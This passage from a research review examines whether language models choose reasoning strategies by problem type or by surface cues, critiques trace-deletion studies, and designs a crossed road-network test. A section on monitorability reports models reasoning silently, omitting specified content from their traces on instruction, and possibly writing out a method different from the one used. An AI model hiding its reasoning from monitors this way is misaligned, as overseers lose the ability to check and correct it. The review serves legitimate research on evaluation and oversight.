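Wang and colleagues interpret the lower rates as a shift from retrieval to reasoning. This is reasonable for planted memories but less so for cues, because they first treat following a cue as evidence that reasoning determines the answer, then treat resisting one as evidence that the model relies more on its reasoning. Both rates are lower in larger models and on mathematics, so a simpler description is that models in these cases are less likely to abandon a correct answer, whether they recalled it or worked it out. The planted memories also came from eight passes of fine-tuning, so they show that a stored answer can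 override reasoning, but not how often this happens with ordinary training data.

The researchers also looked for the parts of R1-Llama-8B that control whether its answer follows the planted memory. They picked the 5% of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose activity best predicted this. Replacing these heads' activity with activity from the unaltered model restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. These heads affect the answer, but they may carry the answer itself rather than a choice between reasoning and recall. Copying their activity from a different question would help distinguish these possibilities, because a general signal to reason should still lead to the right answer for the current question.

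### Do the written steps drive the answer?

If a model already has its answer before it writes the reasoning trace, the strategy in the trace may not be the one that produced the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested this in 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that recover the answer when shown alone. The table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for GSM8K.

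| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, with steps that don't affect the answer, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter. Their measurements are too unreliable to support this. The test prompts still include the question, so a model can judge the review from scratch whichever step is missing, and high sufficiency then shows only that the task is easy.

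The figures for o4-mini are suspicious for a different reason. The model saw the whole review and had only two possible answers, so random guessing would recover the original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time. Most likely, the scoring program often found no readable answer. It counts a missing answer as a changed one, which would also explain the high necessity. A similar scoring error had already affected Claude's results on a news classification task, where correcting how the program read the answers cut necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

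Two independent routes to the answer in a trace are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty recognise that multiple routes can lower necessity, but argue that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. They reason that necessity is at most 1/k with k routes, but that inequality implies at most 1,000 routes.

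Comparisons within one model are more useful because the model and the general procedure stay the same. Claude's necessity was 3% on invented reviews with one clear cue and 35% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. The written steps may matter more when the model has to weigh evidence, though any intervention is also more likely to change the answer to an ambiguous review.

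In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on five open models. They kept only mathematics problems that a model solved with its trace but failed in at least four of five attempts without one. They deleted steps that gave away the answer, cut off each trace once it was sufficient, and sampled five answers for each shortened version. They then removed as many steps as possible while the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five.

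On average, between 18% and 31% of the steps were enough to support the answer. The model needed these traces to solve the problem but could do without most of their steps, so finding that few steps are necessary does not prove that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Removing steps in random order left only slightly more of them (22% to 33%), which suggests that several different subsets of a trace can support the same answer.

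Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a step's hidden states whether it would be among the important ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, before the model had written any later steps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, was right at most about 60% of the time. Counting the steps in a trace can therefore be a poor way to judge which ones are important.

A better way to study a choice of strategy is resampling, which removes a sentence from the trace and has the model write the rest again, many times. Deleting sentences from a finished trace is also the wrong way to study this choice because the later steps stay the same. If a model announces that it will work backwards, deleting the announcement leaves all the backward steps that follow it. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that artificial edits to traces had small and unstable effects on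 decisions compared with resampling. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise defines a step's necessity by replacing it and letting the later steps adapt.

### Correlation, intervention and mediation

A probe shows that a hidden state correlates with a strategy. Steering intervenes on the state, so it can show that changing the state changes the strategy. *Mediation* means that one thing affects another through something in between. Here, the type of problem would affect the strategy through a particular internal state.

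*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single steps. In one causal structure, the computation behind a step affects the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the other, the model still writes the step, but information from before the step drives both the later reasoning and the answer. Both structures could produce the same trace, so telling them apart would require intervening on the computation.

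Even with probing and steering, researchers need a crossed test, which changes the problem itself, to show that a model's choice of strategy depends on the type of problem. If the strategy changes, mediation analysis can then identify the information inside the model that produces the change.

Let m(t, c) be the internal state that seems to represent the type when the model reads a problem of type t with cue c. Researchers could give the model that problem but replace the state with one from a problem of another type t′ with the same cue. If the state carries the effect of type, then

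P(s | t, c, do(m = m(t′, c))) ≈ P(s | t′, c)

where "do" means that the researchers set the state themselves. The model would adopt the strategy that suits t′, although the prompt still poses a problem of type t. As a control, they could insert m(t, c′), from a problem of the same type with a different cue. If the state represents only the type, this should change nothing.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic problems would suit such an experiment. Researchers could write two problems that both mention "an unknown element", one asking for the result and the other for the starting value. They could then take the state that records which quantity is missing in one problem and copy it into the model's processing of the other. They would have to copy only that state, and do so at an early layer. Near the end of the network, the state may already contain the chosen strategy, and copying it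 would transfer the choice without showing what the choice was based on.

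## What the tests cannot establish and how to design better ones

Researchers can plant strategies or copy internal states only in models that they can train or whose internals they can access. For most leading models, they have little more than the outputs, so even calling a problem "out-of-distribution" is often a guess.

### Secret training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the index added companies and indicators that year. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. California and the European Union have passed disclosure laws, but as Orr explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), these require only summaries of the training data. A summary might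 mention mathematics textbooks, but it would not show how often the phrase "original number" came with a solution that worked backwards.

Developers of models with downloadable weights usually don't disclose their training data fully either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable releases its analysts checked included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. But a few developers, including the makers of the OLMo models, do publish their training text, and researchers can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to matching passages among trillions of training tokens.

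A match in the training data shows that the model had a chance to learn that passage, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it had no such chance. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks up the exact passages OLMoTrace looks for, so the true source of a longer snippet no longer ranks first. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that also accepts near matches, lists 36 cases of benchmark contamination that only the looser search flagged.

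Models learn from reworded copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the later-stage training data of Olmo 3 for items with the same content as a test question but different wording. They then fine-tuned models on such duplicates. Scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark, which the models had not seen in any wording, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that only had similar numerical representations produced no such gain. A higher score on unseen questions therefore doesn't show that a model has learned something that carries over to a different test.

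The reverse error is possible too. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) warns that a model may reproduce a passage word for word even when a search for overlapping word sequences finds no match in the training data.

Strategy choice is harder to trace to training data because a strategy is not a string of text. To find out whether a phrase predicted a strategy in training, researchers would have to collect the training problems that contain the phrase, sort them by problem type, and count which strategy each solution used. They could do this for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 problems, but they could only sample a pretraining corpus. Even a complete count would show only that the model could have learned to rely on the phrase.

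### Cues that nobody has tried

Passing a test shows only that the cues in the test didn't mislead the model. Suppose researchers draw m cues at random from a large collection, and a share q of that collection would mislead the model. The chance that none of the m cues reveals the weakness is

(1 − q)^m

If one cue in ten would mislead the model, a test with ten cues misses the problem 35% of the time. A test needs 29 cues to bring that below 5%. These figures are optimistic, because nobody has a complete collection of cues to draw from.

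A failed test is ambiguous for other reasons. The problems may have been harder, or the model may have carried out its strategy poorly. Sometimes the strategy the researchers expected was the wrong one for that model.

### The best strategy depends on the solver

There is good reason not to judge a model's choice of strategy by how a skilled person would solve the problem, although researchers often do. For *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. In geometry, people tended to draw extra lines and use symmetry, while models tended to set up coordinates and do algebra.

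Liang and colleagues then took individual strategies from these solutions and gave them, one at a time, to two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They define the value of a strategy s on problem x as

U(s | x; m, π) = P(correct | x, s, m, π)

where m is the model and π is the prompt and sampling settings. How often a strategy appeared in successful solutions was a poor guide to how much it helped. Advice to set up coordinates or divide a problem into cases often worked better when it came from a model's solution. Advice about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when it came from a person's, although models used those strategies less.

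A model that sets up coordinates on a problem that textbooks solve by symmetry may be choosing well, given its abilities. It might need a different strategy after further training or even under a different prompt.

However, an answer counts as a success even if the model ignored the advice, so U measures the value of a hint rather than the success rate of a strategy. Liang and colleagues also built a program to pick hints for each problem, and trained it on three attempts per problem and strategy. Three attempts give only a rough estimate, since a strategy that works half the time will succeed on all of them or none of them in a quarter of cases. Qwen3-8B still did better with the program's hints, scoring 74.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.3% without hints and 70.7% with hints taken only from human solutions. AIME has 30 questions and the model answered each five times, so the gain over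 no hints is ten more correct answers out of 150.

### Labels and unwritten reasoning

Liang and colleagues sorted strategies into 30 categories and grouped those under five broad subjects. Switching from coordinates to vectors counts as a change of strategy under the 30 categories but not under the five subjects, because both methods are geometry. Two studies of the same traces could therefore disagree about whether a model adapts, just because one uses finer labels. An LLM judge adds its own errors, and may label a trace by the method named early on even when the later steps use a different one.

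A bigger problem is that a model's written reasoning may not contain the strategy it used. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the pretrained model they are built on predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

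In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the tests, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

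Most problems in studies of strategy choice would take a student well under 40 minutes. A model like GPT-6 Astra could solve many of them by one method without writing it down, then write out a different one. Probes may help detect this where researchers have access to the model's internal activity, but tests of closed models need another way to reveal which method the model used.

### What new proofs show

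In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures that had no existing proofs for the systems to recall. This is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat solutions from their training, and no benchmark of solved problems could have provided it.

A new proof is limited evidence that a model chose its method to fit the problem. The proof can be built from known methods, and the model may have tried one because the conjecture resembled others where that method had worked. Mathematicians do this too, often sensibly, but resemblance can mislead. A successful proof doesn't show what the model would have done with a similar-looking conjecture on which the method fails.

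A published proof may also be the one success among many attempts. If a system starts on the right method only 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance that at least one of them uses it, and a program that checks proofs can discard the failures. Such a system could prove new theorems even if its choice of method depended very little on the problem. If people guided the search, they did some of the selection.

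A full record of the attempts would be more informative than the proof because it would show how often the model tried each method, how soon it dropped the ones that failed, and whether those choices changed from one conjecture to the next.

### A crossed test

Strategy selection is easier to study on a small, specially designed puzzle. In this one, 31 towns are joined by one-way roads. The solver knows the starting town and the destination and has to find the only route between them without seeing the map. It can ask a program six questions, each about which roads *leave* a town or which roads *enter* it. An answer counts only if the questions have uncovered every road on the route.

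In a *spreading* network, two roads leave the start and two leave each town they reach, for four steps, until there are 16 end points. One of them is the destination. Only one road enters each town, so a solver who works backwards from the destination needs four questions and never has to guess. A solver who works forwards must choose between two roads at each step. If they follow each branch to its end before trying the next, they reach the eight towns one step short of the end points at their 4th, 5th, 7th, 8th, 11th, 12th, 14th and 15th questions. With six questions, they find the destination in two cases out of eight, or 25%.

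Reversing every road and swapping the start with the destination produces a *merging* network. Working forwards now takes four questions, and working backwards succeeds 25% of the time. The two types of network have the same number of towns, roads and steps, so neither is harder for a solver that chooses well and is equally good at both strategies.

The prompt has to reveal the type, for example by stating that two roads leave the starting town, one road enters the destination, and the rest of the network follows the same pattern.

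The surface cue is the story:

- **Delivery:** A van is about to leave Arden for Selby. Which route should it take?
- **Investigation:** A van stolen in Arden has turned up in Selby. Which route did it take?

Both stories give the same facts, but the first suggests working forwards and the second suggests working backwards, as detectives do. Pairing each story with each type makes four combinations, and in two of them the story suggests the worse strategy.

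The solver doesn't have the map and must ask for every road, so its questions show which direction it is working in, even if it reasons silently. This test therefore needs no LLM judge.

The test would be too easy if the cue had no influence on the model. To check for this, researchers could add networks that branch equally from both ends, where neither strategy is better. If the investigation story doesn't make a model work backwards more often on these, then the model's resistance to the story on other networks is little evidence that it fits its strategy to the problem. Researchers could also create the association themselves by fine-tuning a small open model only on spreading networks with the investigation story and merging networks with the delivery story. The other two combinations would then differ from the fine-tuning data in a known way.

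### Forced strategies, new stories and pictures

To measure execution, the program can leave one kind of question unanswered. If it reports only the roads that leave a town, the solver has to work forwards. This restriction is more reliable than an instruction, which a model might ignore. Each model should attempt both types of problem in both directions.

These forced runs also show which strategy is better for the model being tested. Suppose a model is so bad at working backwards that it does better working forwards even on spreading networks. Always working forwards would then be the right choice for that model, and researchers shouldn't count it as a habit.

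The two stories above are for developing the test. The final version needs other stories, such as ones about river pollution, family trees or electrical faults, that nobody has used for fine-tuning or for adjusting the prompts. By the earlier calculation, 29 of these would usually reveal a weakness that affects one story in ten, if they are a fair sample of the stories that might matter.

In the image version, a picture replaces the sentence about the roads. It shows arrows leaving the start and entering the destination, with fog covering everything between them. The story stays neutral, and the cue is now the drawing style, either a printed road map or a detective's pinboard with photographs and string. Each style appears with each type.

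The model also attempts each puzzle with a written description in place of the picture, such as "two arrows leave the green dot and one arrow enters the red dot", so that researchers don't mistake an error in reading the picture for a poor choice of strategy. Two people should check that each description matches its picture and doesn't hint at a direction.

People should take the same test, including the forced runs, so that researchers can see whether the stories mislead them too. Their choices are useful for comparison but don't show which strategy a model should use, because the better strategy has to be established separately for people and for each model. A person who has just solved five puzzles backwards may continue out of habit, as Luchins's subjects did, whereas researchers can give a model each puzzle in a new conversation. The fairest comparison therefore uses only each person's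 first puzzle, but this requires a new participant for every data point. To recruit fewer people, researchers could give each person a few puzzles in random order and report the results for the first one separately.

### What each kind of solver would do

The table shows four idealised solvers that never change direction once they start. The first four columns of figures give the share of attempts that work backwards. The first three solvers carry out both strategies without mistakes. The last chooses by type but completes the better strategy only 62.5% of the time.

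| Solver | Spreading, investigation | Spreading, delivery | Merging, investigation | Merging, delivery | Accuracy, free choice | Accuracy, forced to use the better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-reader | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cue-reader | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Fixed habit (always forwards) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Poor execution | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

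Three of the four solvers have the same accuracy when they choose freely. The cue-reader, for example, succeeds every time in two combinations and 25% of the time in the other two, which averages 62.5%. The forced runs identify the solver with poor execution, and the direction of the questions separates the cue-reader from the solver with a fixed habit.

Real models will fall somewhere between these rows, so it helps to calculate the size of each influence. The effect of type is the average change in the share of backward attempts when only the type changes, and the effect of the cue is the average change when only the story changes. Suppose a model works backwards in 95%, 70%, 40% and 10% of attempts, in the order of the table. The effect of type is then the average of 95 − 40 and 70 − 10, or 57.5 percentage points. The effect of the cue is the average of 95 − 70 and 40 − 10, or 27.5 percentage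 points. This model chooses mostly by type, but the story also has a considerable influence.

Some models will change direction partway. With six questions, a solver can waste two on the wrong direction and still finish in the other, so accuracy alone would not distinguish it from one that chose the right direction from the start. Researchers should therefore record both the first question and the strategy that found the route. The prompt already reveals the problem type, so a model that starts the wrong way and then corrects itself probably followed the story or a habit first and used the information about the roads later.

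A model may also have learned from a computer science textbook in its training data that it is best to search from whichever end of the problem has fewer branches. If it applies that rule here regardless of the story, it still counts as a type-reader, because its choice depends on the feature that determines which strategy works.

### How many puzzles are enough

Suppose a model chooses the better strategy 90% of the time when the story suggests it and 80% of the time when the story suggests the other one. To detect a difference between shares p₁ and p₂, each combination needs about

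n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

puzzles. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 puzzles per combination and 800 in total. The image version needs another 800. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect, and telling 85% from 90% takes nearly 700 puzzles per combination.

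Labelling errors increase the number of puzzles a test needs. If a judge mislabelled one trace in ten, true rates of 80% and 90% would appear as 74% and 82%, and each combination would need more than 400 puzzles to tell them apart.

Using the same network with both stories can reduce the number needed, because each puzzle then serves as its own control. If the misleading story changes some choices from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, about 76 pairs are enough. If a model's two choices on the same network are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number, which stays at about 200.

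Repeated attempts at the same puzzle provide less information than attempts at new puzzles. Ten networks with 20 attempts each provide 200 results, but attempts at the same network tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19. Similarly, if all 200 puzzles in a combination used a single story, the result would be precise for that story but provide little evidence about any other.
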